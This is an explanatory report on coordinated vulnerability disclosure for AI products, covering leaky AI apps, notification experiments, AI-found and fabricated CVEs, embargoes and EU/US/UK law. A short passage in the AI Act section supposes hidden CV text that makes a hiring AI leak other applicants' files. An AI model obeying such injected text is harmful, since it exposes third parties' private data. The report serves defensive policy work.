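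In May 2026 the security company Red Access said it had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) confirmed several cases, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank. Some of the tools made apps public unless the owner changed a setting.

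Lovable and Base44 complained that Red Access had not given them the addresses of the apps. Replit's chief executive said his company had received 24 hours' notice and no list of affected users. The platforms also argued that a public app is not in itself a security flaw, and Base44 said the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. The complaint about the missing addresses is reasonable, because Red Access knew which apps were exposed but the platforms knew how to contact the owners, and a complete warning required both. Some apps went offline after Axios's checks, once their owners had been told.

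A similar mistake affected many AI chat apps that store data with Firebase, a Google service for app developers. The best-known was Chat & Ask AI, a "wrapper" that lets users choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, a researcher called Harry could read 300 million messages, including some about suicide, from more than 25 million users. The model providers could not have fixed this, because the messages were in the app maker's database.

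Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that Harry scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the same error in 103. heise's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* reports that Firehound, the public directory of affected apps, listed 198 apps at the time, 196 of them with accessible data. Neither figure shows how common the problem is, because it is unclear how the apps were chosen. Firehound named the apps publicly but showed detailed results only to approved users, and an app maker could have its entry removed after fixing the problem.

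According to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*, Codeway, which makes Chat & Ask AI, received a warning about the misconfiguration on 20 January 2026 and reportedly fixed all its apps within hours. A warning that reaches the right person does not always lead to a prompt fix. 404 Media's *Multiple Hackers Warned Anti-Porn App Quittr About Security Issue for Months* describes an app founder who thanked a researcher for reporting the same kind of Firebase error and promised a fix within hours, but had not made it months later.

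The largest recent attempt to contact app makers covered Android apps of every kind. *1.4 Billion user records exposed by insecure Firebase instances* (MrBruh, 2026) describes a scan of 1.5 million apps, of which 11,126 exposed user records. From 28 December 2025, the researcher sent 9,889 emails to the contact addresses in Google's app store, and 8,270 were delivered. A month later, 21 people had replied and 228 apps had been fixed, just under 3 per cent of the number of emails delivered. The holidays may have lowered the response, and some of the fixes might have happened without the emails.

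MrBruh also gave Google the list. Google's support team replied that it could not process outside lists to notify project owners, and that it had automatic alerts for insecure settings. Its bounty team closed the report as intended behaviour, since Google cannot tell which customers want their data open and might break working apps if it intervened. That is a good reason not to change customers' settings without asking, but a much weaker reason not to forward a warning, which would have let the owners decide.

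### Experiments with mass notification

MrBruh had no comparison group, so the campaign cannot show how many fixes the emails caused. Two experiments from 2016 can show how many fixes their warnings caused. The first, *Hey, You Have a Problem* by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, studied 44,790 vulnerable websites. Most ran outdated versions of WordPress, a popular publishing program, and updates were already available. The other 925 had flaws that let attackers run scripts in visitors' browsers, and the sites' owners probably didn't know about them.

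The researchers randomly divided the sites into five equal groups. They emailed a different type of contact for each of four groups: standard addresses such as "webmaster", the registered owner of the web address, the hosting company, and coordinators such as national response teams. They sent two reminders over a month and did not contact the fifth group until the end.

| Who received the warning | Reports viewed: WordPress | Reports viewed: other flaws | Fixed: WordPress | Fixed: other flaws |
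|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard addresses | 3.1% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Registered owner | 6.3% | 16.2% | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| Hosting company | 5.4% | 14.1% | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Coordinators | 6.9% | 37.8% | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| Nobody | – | – | 23.3% | 2.2% |

Warnings raised the share of WordPress sites that were fixed by only about 2.5 percentage points. Most fixes came from ordinary updating, since nearly a quarter of the sites whose owners were not warned were also fixed by the end of the study. For the other flaws, which had no update to install, warned owners were almost six times as likely to make a repair as unwarned owners.

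Most warnings never reached anyone who could use them. Recipients viewed only 5.8 per cent of the 35,832 reports, but about 40 per cent of the viewed reports led to a fix. Half the WordPress sites in the first group had no working standard address. Five hosting companies responsible for 2,082 sites opened no reports, and another host threatened to sue the researchers' university.

In the second experiment, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, contacted thousands of network operators about exposed industrial control systems, gaps in firewalls, and servers that attackers could use to flood other networks with traffic. Between 86 and 93 per cent of the contacts sent no reply, not even an automatic one. The most effective message was a detailed email in English, sent directly to the network's registered contact. Two weeks later, recipients of that email were 2.4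 times as likely as the comparison group to have fixed at least one firewall problem, and three times as likely to have fixed at least one exposed control system. The email had no measurable effect on the servers that could be used for flooding. Even in the best result, only 18 per cent of contacts fixed anything, and most of those who repaired one machine left others vulnerable.

Who sent the warning mattered more than how it was worded. Warnings sent through the US response team, US-CERT, did no better than sending no warning. Detailed emails did better than short ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Translating emails into German or Dutch seems to have made them less effective, and some recipients took them for phishing. A second round of warnings a month later had no effect, although Stock and colleagues found that their reminders, sent sooner, got more people to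 open the reports.

Publicity probably helps. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos list a 57 per cent mitigation rate for a campaign about Heartbleed, a famous 2014 bug in the OpenSSL encryption library. Stock and colleagues suggest that media coverage may partly explain why their own results differed.

### From websites to AI deployers

*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2021) attributes the disappointing results of earlier campaigns to trouble reaching website owners, mistrust, and a sense that the problem was unimportant. An outside researcher would probably find AI deployers even harder to reach. Anyone can scan a public website and look up a contact for its address, but outsiders can't see an assistant that a hospital uses internally or the copied skill inside it.

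The application vendor or model provider is far better placed to warn deployers, because a deployer that pays for a hosted service has an account and a billing address. Stock and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Google contacted the owners of hacked websites through the console they used to manage their sites. Direct contact made a clean-up 50 per cent more likely and shortened infections by 62 per cent. Those owners had an unusually strong motive to act, since their sites had already been attacked. Still, a warning in a product's control panel should reach more deployers than a stranger's email, and few would mistake it for phishing.

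Going by the website figures, a researcher who emailed 1,000 AI deployers without such help would get about 58 to read the report and 23 to fix the flaw. This is only a rough guide. A hosted product may need no action from deployers, so it matters less how many of them read the report. But the share of readers who act could easily be lower than 40 per cent, because flaws in AI products can be harder to fix. The WordPress owners had a free update waiting, whereas the owner of a Lovable app had to work out correct access rules, and a deployer worried about prompt injection may have to give up a useful function.

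When suppliers further upstream fix a flaw, fewer people need to be persuaded to act. In the 2016 website study, one supplier corrected a script and fixed nine sites at once. *Didn't You Hear Me* (Stock, 2018), a later experiment on more than 24,000 web domains, reports that one hosting company was responsible for 30 per cent of the sites with one type of exposed file. AI platforms have at least as much influence over the apps built on them, and safer defaults would protect every new app.

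A platform could go as far as quarantining existing apps, isolating a vulnerable one until its owner repairs it. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied quarantine as an alternative to warnings that owners ignore. Quarantining a company's AI assistant could stop work that depends on it, however, and some apps are open on purpose. A milder option is to ask the owner. A commentator quoted in 404 Media's *App for Quitting Porn Leaked Users' Masturbation Habits* suggests that Google could require developers to confirm explicitly that they want open access, and says Amazon has successfully added similar protections to its S3 storage service. Confirming would take a few seconds, and owners who had never heard of the setting would learn about it before anyone else found their data.

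## How do vulnerabilities found by AI change coordinated disclosure?

AI tools can now read source code, find vulnerabilities and write working exploits. Attackers can use them as well as defenders, which makes slow repairs more dangerous. A researcher who knows of one flaw can use these tools to look for it in other products, which makes it easier to work out whom to tell. But other people can use them to find the same flaw before the embargo ends. Maintainers also have to check a growing number of reports, some of which describe bugs that don't exist.

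### Searching for copies

In the ShadowMQ case, a comment at the top of a file was one clue that developers had copied the code. A language model can look for the underlying mistake instead, even where someone has renamed or rewritten the code. *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Push With New Patch the Planet Initiative* describes one such system from Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software. The system extracts patterns from past CVE records, searches other projects for related flaws and filters the results before a person reviews them.

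Researchers in the programme also used differential testing. They gave several implementations of one protocol identical input and looked for differences in behaviour, which may point to a vulnerability. Preparing such tests used to take weeks or months, but took days with OpenAI's coding agent. The method works for mistakes that only some developers made. If every implementation has the same weakness, they will all behave alike and the test won't detect it.

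AI can also help with the routine work of coordination. At the CVE Program's forum on AI-found vulnerabilities on 30 July 2026, some participants said AI saved them effort in finding contacts and translating messages.

None of this produces a complete list of affected products. A tool can search only the code it has access to, which excludes most hosted chatbots and private systems such as a hospital's internal assistant. Even in the code it can search, it may miss most variants of a vulnerability, as Dong and colleagues' tool did.

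Each vulnerable copy that a tool finds also creates work for its owner. According to SecurityWeek, researchers in Patch the Planet confirm the findings, remove duplicates and develop patches before they contact maintainers. More than 30 projects have joined. Ready-made patches are especially useful for copied code, because otherwise every owner has to write a fix. Chris Nims of Capital One told the CVE forum that about 80 per cent of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no changes, though people still reviewed them. That share would probably be lower for patches from people outside a project.

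### What the counts measure

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities were published in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for all of 2025. That count had already passed the 96,000 forecast in September for the full year.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares disclosures with actual attacks between January 2025 and August 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, as Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports. Attacks increased as well:

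| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities that attackers exploited | 127 | 141 |
| Average per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Exploited before the vendor knew (zero-days), average per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities that Google rates high-risk | 28 | 75 |

Without the zero-days, about three vulnerabilities a month remain in 2025 and nearly seven a month in 2026. Attackers began using these after the vendor had learned of them. Google says it is "possible" that attackers are using AI to study patches and advisories, but does not say it has seen them do so. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software that one group of attackers was exploiting within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within a week. That speed is a serious problem when the flaw is in a common library, because a fix can take weeks to reach deployers through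 application vendors.

Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23 per cent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. At the CVE forum, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that "the Vulnpocalypse is cancelled" because only a small share of vulnerabilities needs urgent action. Gamblin said that the CVE Program exists to name vulnerabilities, and that its list is longer partly because more organisations are looking for and reporting them. Talk of an apocalypse leads managers to make bad decisions, and they would do better to track attacks and repairs.

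This argument is useful to a deployer choosing what to patch first. It is less useful to a maintainer, who has to read a report before knowing whether it belongs to the 0.23 per cent. The number of exploited vulnerabilities has also risen, although their share is tiny.

How much of the growth is due to AI is unknown, because CVE records have no standard tag for AI-found flaws and, as Google notes, cloud companies often fix such flaws without requesting an ID. Greig (2026), writing about the same data in The Record, adds that a few vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, account for many of the year's disclosures. Submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database had already grown by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Ben Edwards, also of Empirical Security, told the forum that there were signs of recent acceleration but warned against relying on anecdotes. Since people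 have to review a finding before it becomes a CVE record, the published count may lag well behind the number of flaws the tools have found.

The flaws that Google could attribute to AI were more serious on average. Half let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the others. Google thinks this is largely because of which targets researchers choose for their tools. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports an estimate from VulnCheck of the share exploited that is higher than Google's 0.23 per cent, but the two companies counted different sets of vulnerabilities, so the gap may mean little.

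The forum's own evidence is much weaker. More than 700 people registered, and hundreds answered live polls, which the organisers called a beta test. Some said they were receiving ten times as many reports as before, with more duplicates and false alarms, while a smaller group had noticed no real change. Many said that report quality had fallen, but others said it had recently improved. Based on these answers, the strain seems to be worst among people who check reports and assign IDs, but the polls can't measure how severe it is.

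A large share of this work involves software for building AI products. Google counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software over the 20 months, more than 1,500 of them in 2026. Half of the 2026 total was in frameworks for coordinating agents, such as Flowise and Langflow, and 212 were in programs that run models, such as vLLM. Many other products contain these components, so a backlog at one project can delay the fix for all of them.

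### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

In late July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 advisories, many of them about SQLite. Analysts at the security company JFrog concluded that 54 were fabricated and that one described a real bug. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how they tested six of the SQLite advisories against the source code. One attributed the bug to a function that did not yet exist in the version it named. Another cited lines 3,555 and 3,575 of a file with 2,706 lines. None of the sample attacks caused a crash.

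The false reports had still received CVE IDs and high severity scores. Red Hat first rated one at 10.0, the maximum, and later lowered it to 7.6. Anyone can request an ID through MITRE's public form, and Berger notes that no step in the process requires someone to reproduce the bug. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, describes CNAs that assign IDs for vulnerabilities in other people's software as working on an "honor system", because they often lack the money or access to check the reports. MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July.

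JFrog has strong evidence that the bugs were invented. Its evidence that an AI wrote the advisories is weaker, because it relies partly on an AI-text detector, and such detectors make mistakes. The false advisories would do the same damage if a person had written them. A huge number of products contain SQLite, so a false record can set off alerts at companies that have never dealt with SQLite's developers. An AI agent that patches software automatically might change working code to fix a bug that doesn't exist.

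SQLite's lead developer, Richard Hipp, learned of the records from outside security analysts. He says in *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, a thread on the project's forum, that MITRE never contacted the team (Hipp, 2026). When someone suggested that SQLite become a CNA, which would let it decide first whether to assign IDs for flaws in its own code, he replied that he had "enough process in my life already". Maintainers of small AI projects with far fewer resources are likely to feel the same.

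Better-written reports may not help maintainers much. Forum participants said that obvious nonsense was disappearing, but that wrong reports now often looked professional. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, are developing a tool called MINT that checks whether the files and functions in a report exist before a maintainer reads it. That check would have caught several of the SQLite fabrications, but it would miss a report that cites real code and describes it incorrectly.

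### Do embargoes still make sense?

On 28 April 2026, Stanley, a maintainer who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, raised this question on oss-security, a mailing list about flaws in open-source software. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) was tempted to assume that anyone could find a bug that a researcher had found with AI, and to stop keeping such bugs secret. The projects allowed embargoes of up to 90 days.

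In a follow-up the next day, Stanley gave three reasons for publishing reports as soon as they arrive. The coordinators had so many private cases that they were breaking embargoes by accident. Developers were using public AI services to write fixes, which might expose the details to the companies running those services and eventually to other users. And a public report would let many more people help with the fix.

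Colleagues had defended the existing practice, arguing that some business contracts with AI companies promise to keep one customer's information away from others. They said new data takes about six months to reach a public model, so a 90-day embargo would end first. They also argued that using AI is slow and expensive, and that someone with enough time and money could always have found any bug. Stanley doubted that all AI companies would keep their promises or that the six-month delay would last, but settled for using embargoes only when necessary and taking care with public AI services in the meantime.

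Leaks through training data are probably the least important concern in this debate, because a rival could find the same flaw without a leak by running the same model on the same code. There is some evidence that this happens. Ken Williams of Broadcom told the CVE forum that companies find flaws internally and receive reports of the same flaws from outsiders months later. In a 2026 case involving the programming language PHP, the security companies Calif and Wiz independently found the same critical flaw.

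Suppose that people outside an embargo find a particular flaw at a steady rate, on average once every 90 days. The chance that someone finds it during a 90-day embargo is then 63 per cent (1 − *e*⁻¹), compared with 39 per cent for a 45-day embargo and 14 per cent for a two-week one. Nobody has measured the real rate, and a finder who reports the flaw privately does no harm. Leaving vendors out of an embargo makes a leak less likely, but only a shorter embargo reduces the chance that an outsider finds the flaw before the embargo ends. A shared flaw is also easier to rediscover than an ordinary one, because people can come across it in any of the affected products.

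Immediate publication is riskier when several projects share a flaw. If a project has copied the flawed code from three others, publicly asking for help fixing it reveals the flaw in all four to attackers. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. Madhavapeddy concludes that embargoes have become less effective and that projects need to release fixes faster. But AI agents also make early public reports more dangerous, because attackers need less skill to use them.

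In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues that AI's speed should not override a process built on people and trust. For most shared flaws, a short embargo seems better than none, as long as the vendors can use the time productively.

### AI companies as researcher CNAs

The CVE Program's pilot for frontier AI companies would let them assign CVE IDs to flaws that their models find in other people's products. The conditions are stricter than those for an ordinary CNA:

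- **Scope checks.** The company must not assign an ID if the supplier is itself a CNA or appears on the programme's list of partners under another one. If the product's security policy names a different CNA, the company has to work with that CNA unless restrictive terms make this impossible.
- **The supplier's choice.** The company must tell the supplier that it may use any CNA it likes. If a supplier is not a CNA, and no other CNA has acted after 72 hours, the company may assign the ID and publish the record.
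- **Validation.** A person has to confirm each finding, with evidence that others can reproduce. The company should not assign an ID for an attack that works only in unsupported or unrealistic installations.
- **Duplicates.** The company must check for overlapping findings and consult the supervising Root when it is unclear who is responsible.
- **Repairs.** The company should propose a fix or workaround where feasible, unless the maintainers have said they don't want one, and answer reasonable questions about alternatives.

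After six months, the programme will review the results, including the burden on others, and decide whether to continue, change, expand or end the pilot.

The pilot's requirements for human validation and reproducible evidence would have stopped the fake SQLite records, but they bind only the AI companies that join. The pilot would also help small vendors that aren't CNAs, because the organisation that knows the flaw best would write the record. Its recommendation is to give priority to these vendors and to suppliers that don't respond.

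The 72-hour wait is harder to justify for these vendors. On its own, it would let an AI company publish a record three days after first emailing a two-person start-up. The pilot also requires companies to notify suppliers before publication and to minimise avoidable exposure. These requirements should normally mean a longer wait, but the pilot doesn't specify how many days.

The pilot doesn't require a company that finds a flaw to look for it elsewhere, which is the main gap for flaws with many owners. An AI company could follow every rule while reporting the same flaw in 40 apps one by one, without mentioning that they all contain the same library. The duplicate check might reveal the connection. Requiring companies to search for related products and name the original code in each record would use the ability that makes them valuable as researchers. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that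 AI tools are already finding flaws in components and abandoned projects where nobody clearly has the job of assigning an ID.

### OpenAI's five-stage plan

OpenAI proposed its plan in October 2026, after a two-month effort to fix two critical flaws in PHP. By some estimates, more than 70 per cent of websites run on PHP, and the flaws could let attackers run their own code on those sites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a statement of 21 October, credits Calif with finding one flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol and Wiz with discovering both independently. The plan has five stages, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes:

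1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the bug and build a fix. They use advanced models to look for ways around the patch and for variants of the flaw.
2. Affected organisations get early notice. A software distributor might adapt the fix for an older release, and a security company might write filters that block the attack.
3. The group brings in governments. For PHP, these included CISA and the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force.
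4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

Whether an organisation hears about a flaw early depends on how well it can protect others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep sensitive information safe. Comparable organisations should get equal treatment, each should receive only the details it needs, and the maintainers have the final say. The group reconsiders the timetable if attackers start using the flaw, if news of it leaks, if a public patch reveals it, or if slow repairs increase the danger.

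In the PHP case, the flaws stayed secret for most of the two months. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the process then broke down at disclosure. Companies rushed to install the patches, and many websites had already gone offline as a precaution. The result was mixed even though the case had one group of maintainers, a large coalition and help from governments. OpenAI expects similar findings to "increase sharply", and few AI frameworks could count on that much attention for each one.

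The plan suits a flaw in a common library, where one team writes the fix and many others need time to prepare. Its search for variants could also find copies that the maintainers didn't know about. But small application vendors would often miss the early notice, because they protect few other organisations and may have no secure way to receive a report. Their customers would then still be waiting for a patch after the flaw became public. OpenAI has asked for advice on how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks and how long the private period should last.

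The plan is less suited to code that several projects have copied, or to a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, because no single group of maintainers can make the final decision. One project might want to publish next week and another next month. Someone would have to get them to agree on a date, as CERT/CC already tries to do. An AI company whose competitors are among the affected vendors would be an awkward choice of coordinator.

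## What does the law require of vendors, and how does it protect researchers?

Most of the disclosure practices described so far are voluntary. Since 11 September 2026, however, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, has required companies that sell software in the EU to report vulnerabilities that attackers are using. Most of the CRA's other requirements start on 11 December 2027. Researchers have gained much less from recent law, and in many countries a well-meant test can still be a crime.

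### Which AI products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The CRA applies to "products with digital elements", which means hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Coverage doesn't depend on whether a product contains AI, but it depends largely on where the software runs. The European Commission published non-binding guidance on this in July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the CRA covers an app or browser extension that people install, but usually not a web application that they only open in a browser.

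This divides AI products rather awkwardly. A coding agent that runs on a developer's laptop is in scope, and so is a support chatbot that a shop installs on its own server. The same chatbot is generally out of scope if the vendor hosts it and the shop's customers reach it through a website.

The CRA covers a hosted service if an installed product cannot perform one of its functions without the service, and the product's maker designed the service or had it designed. A model provider's phone app needs the provider's own servers, so the CRA should cover both. If an application vendor's phone app calls a rented model, the vendor would be responsible for its app and its own servers but probably not for the model, because the CRA excludes cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, covers medium-sized and larger cloud providers, but it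 deals mainly with how they protect their networks and report serious incidents.

Many AI libraries are open source. A company that charges for one counts as its manufacturer, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Free software is usually exempt unless its maker earns money from it in another way, such as by requiring users to hand over personal data. Foundations that support free projects for commercial use are "open-source software stewards" and have lighter duties, while a lone volunteer who maintains a free library has none. It is unclear whether downloadable models count as software, because the CRA defines software as computer code and a file of weights is mostly numbers.

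### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

A manufacturer must report a vulnerability when it learns that the vulnerability is "actively exploited", meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration does not meet that test, however serious the flaw.

If a vendor becomes reasonably certain that attackers are exploiting its coding agent, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, naming the EU countries where it knows the product is available. Within 72 hours of becoming reasonably certain, it must describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what users can do. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The vendor must also tell affected users, and the authorities may do so if it fails to.

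The reports go through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform was live by mid-September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). Each report goes to both ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally the one in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment. That CSIRT forwards the report to its counterparts wherever the product is available.

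The duty also covers products the manufacturer no longer supports, as Addleshaw Goddard points out. It does not cover attacks the manufacturer knew about before 11 September. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The CRA exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but not for missing the later ones.

These reports increase the number of people who know about a flaw under embargo. A report on a product sold throughout the EU could reach 27 national teams and ENISA. At CERT/CC's illustrative rate of one leak per 1,000 parties, those 28 bodies would add a leak risk of about 3 per cent. The first CSIRT to receive a report may delay forwarding it while coordinated disclosure is under way, but ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such delays as exceptional. The extra risk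 seems acceptable because at least one attacker already knows about the flaw.

### The duties that start in December 2027

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to:

- publish a contact address for vulnerability reports, and adopt and follow a coordinated disclosure policy;
- fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates, normally free, for at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time;
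- describe each vulnerability publicly once an update is available, including its severity and what users should do;
- keep a software bill of materials that lists at least the product's top-level components;
- report a flaw in a component to whoever makes or maintains it, and share any fix they have written.

The first of these should make a considerable difference, since more than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues surveyed had no reporting channel. But the CRA does not require the policy to include a safe harbour or to accept reports of jailbreaks, so a vendor could comply while promising researchers very little.

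The duty to publish would make silent fixes harder to justify in installed products, although a manufacturer may wait until users have had a chance to patch if publishing sooner would be too dangerous. The bill of materials will be of limited help to deployers because a manufacturer doesn't have to show it to customers or list components inside other components, where a shared flaw may be.

The duty to report a component's flaw also has exceptions. According to Addleshaw Goddard, under the Commission's guidance a manufacturer need not report if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows, if the component no longer has a maintainer, or if the manufacturer no longer relies on the original maintainer for new versions or fixes. The last exception fits most forks. A company that copied code from vLLM and now maintains its own version would probably not have to tell vLLM's maintainers about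 a flaw in that code. The exception is understandable because the original may have changed greatly, but warnings about copied code are already the most likely to get lost.

### One flawed library in 40 products

To illustrate these duties, suppose 40 different vendors in the EU market sell the 40 AI apps from the earlier example, which all contain the same flawed library. Ten of the apps run only in a browser and support no installed product, so they are out of scope. The other 30 are installed products. In five of those, the faulty part of the library never runs. Attackers could exploit the flaw in the remaining 25, and the vendors of three of these apps have good evidence that attackers have done so.

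| Products | Duties in December 2026 | Added duties from 11 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 installed apps under attack | Report to the CSIRT and ENISA; tell affected users | Tell the library's maintainers, fix the flaw, publish the details |
| 22 installed apps that attackers could exploit | None | The same |
| 5 installed apps where the faulty code never runs | None | Tell the maintainers; otherwise act according to the risk |
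| 10 browser-only apps | None | None |

The right-hand column applies if the vendors release their apps after the 2027 date. The new duties apply to older products only after a substantial modification.

At present, three of the 40 vendors must report the flaw, and each may have to submit three reports. None has to tell the library's maintainers. A foundation that supports the library and helps develop it must report any attacks it learns of, but a lone volunteer does not have to. After December 2027, the first vendor to find the flaw will have to notify the maintainers. The other 29 can skip this step if they confirm that the maintainers already know, so the maintainers might get anywhere from one report to 30.

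The CRA does not require any vendor to warn the other 39. A national CSIRT could do this, because NIS2 gives certain CSIRTs the task of contacting affected companies and managing vulnerabilities that affect several of them. How well they do this for AI products will depend on whether they can find out who uses the library, and the CRA does not require vendors to give them a list.

The CRA lets anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability in a covered product to a CSIRT or ENISA, even before anyone has exploited it. Individuals can use the same platform, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page. A researcher who had found all 30 installed apps could therefore give the full list to one coordinator. However, the coordinator may deal with mandatory reports first, so a voluntary report about an unexploited flaw could wait some time.

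### Incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report harm, but a vulnerability may not have hurt anyone yet. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes many tools for recruitment, credit scoring and education. They must report "serious incidents", meaning malfunctions or other events that lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only ten days for a death and two for a widespread breach or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

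Suppose an employer installs a program that ranks job applicants, and a researcher discovers that text hidden in a CV can make it reveal other applicants' files. Neither law requires anyone to report this vulnerability until someone exploits it. If a criminal does, the vendor has to report it under the CRA within 24 hours, and under the AI Act only if one of the listed harms follows. If the program instead unlawfully rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin, no attacker is involved and the CRA does not apply, but the provider may have to report a serious incident under the AI Act.

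Article 73 reports also go to a different recipient, the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. Neither the provider nor that authority has to tell vendors whose products run on the same model, and the report might not identify the underlying flaw.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. If that change is in force, most providers have no Article 73 reports to make yet, because the duty depends on a system being classed as high-risk. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission gained the power to enforce that duty in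 August 2026.

A high-risk AI product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the CRA's security requirements and its official declaration demonstrates this.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no general federal law that requires AI vendors to report vulnerabilities or accept reports of them. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that agencies share information about AI threats and vulnerabilities, but it is a policy statement and does not bind companies. Longpre and colleagues describe both the plan and Article 73 as beginning to mandate incident reporting, which overstates what the plan does. A 2024 House bill would have had NIST add AI vulnerabilities to its national database, but it expired when that Congress ended.

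The closest thing to a broad federal duty is CIRCIA, a 2022 law that provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io, the rule implementing it could cover more than 300,000 organisations, but CISA had not yet published the final version in early May. Under such a rule, a hospital might have to report an attack through its AI assistant, but the company that made the assistant would not have to report the flaw. California has required large AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents since January 2026, but this also leaves out most vulnerabilities.

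Some agency decisions affect disclosure more directly. In 2020 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies, so a researcher who finds a flaw in an agency's public chatbot should at least have an address to write to. In April 2026, however, NIST stopped routinely adding details to every record in the National Vulnerability Database. It now prioritizes vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using and those in critical software or software the federal government uses. *Policy Pulse* reports that about 29,000 older records have no scheduled review.

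This change is likely to hurt customers of small AI vendors most. MITRE's records for those vendors are often brief, and if NIST adds nothing, customers may get a CVE ID with no severity score and no product data for their scanners to match.

Since April 2024, the United Kingdom's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has required makers of consumer connected devices to publish a contact for security reports and to say when reporters can expect an acknowledgement and updates. These rules cover a smart speaker with a built-in assistant but not a chatbot sold as software alone. They are therefore narrower than the EU's CRA, whose duty to publish a contact is not yet in force. Under a voluntary government code of practice from January 2025, developers and operators of other AI products should publish a disclosure process.

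### Computer misuse and copyright law

A researcher's main legal worry is usually computer misuse law. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and both prosecutors and companies can bring cases under it. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the law, ruling that people do not break it merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. A researcher who tries jailbreaks from their own account, against the provider's terms, therefore probably risks a contract dispute at worst. The legal risk is greater if their prompt injection retrieves another customer's order, because they were not entitled to access that data.

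The US Justice Department told its prosecutors in May 2022 not to bring charges under that law for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must be testing for a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make people safer. Looking for flaws to extort money from a system's owner does not qualify. *Policy Pulse* notes that the policy was still in effect in May 2026 but does not bind courts, companies that want to sue, or states with their own computer crime laws. The policy is also written in terms of security flaws, so it is uncertain whether it protects tests for racial bias or dangerous medical advice.

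US copyright law also restricts researchers. Section 1201 prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Library of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for another to cover studying AI models for bias and other harmful output. The Library refused in October, on the Copyright Office's advice. The Office accepted that the research was valuable but found that the obstacles were mostly companies' terms of service and account bans, which an exemption could not remove.

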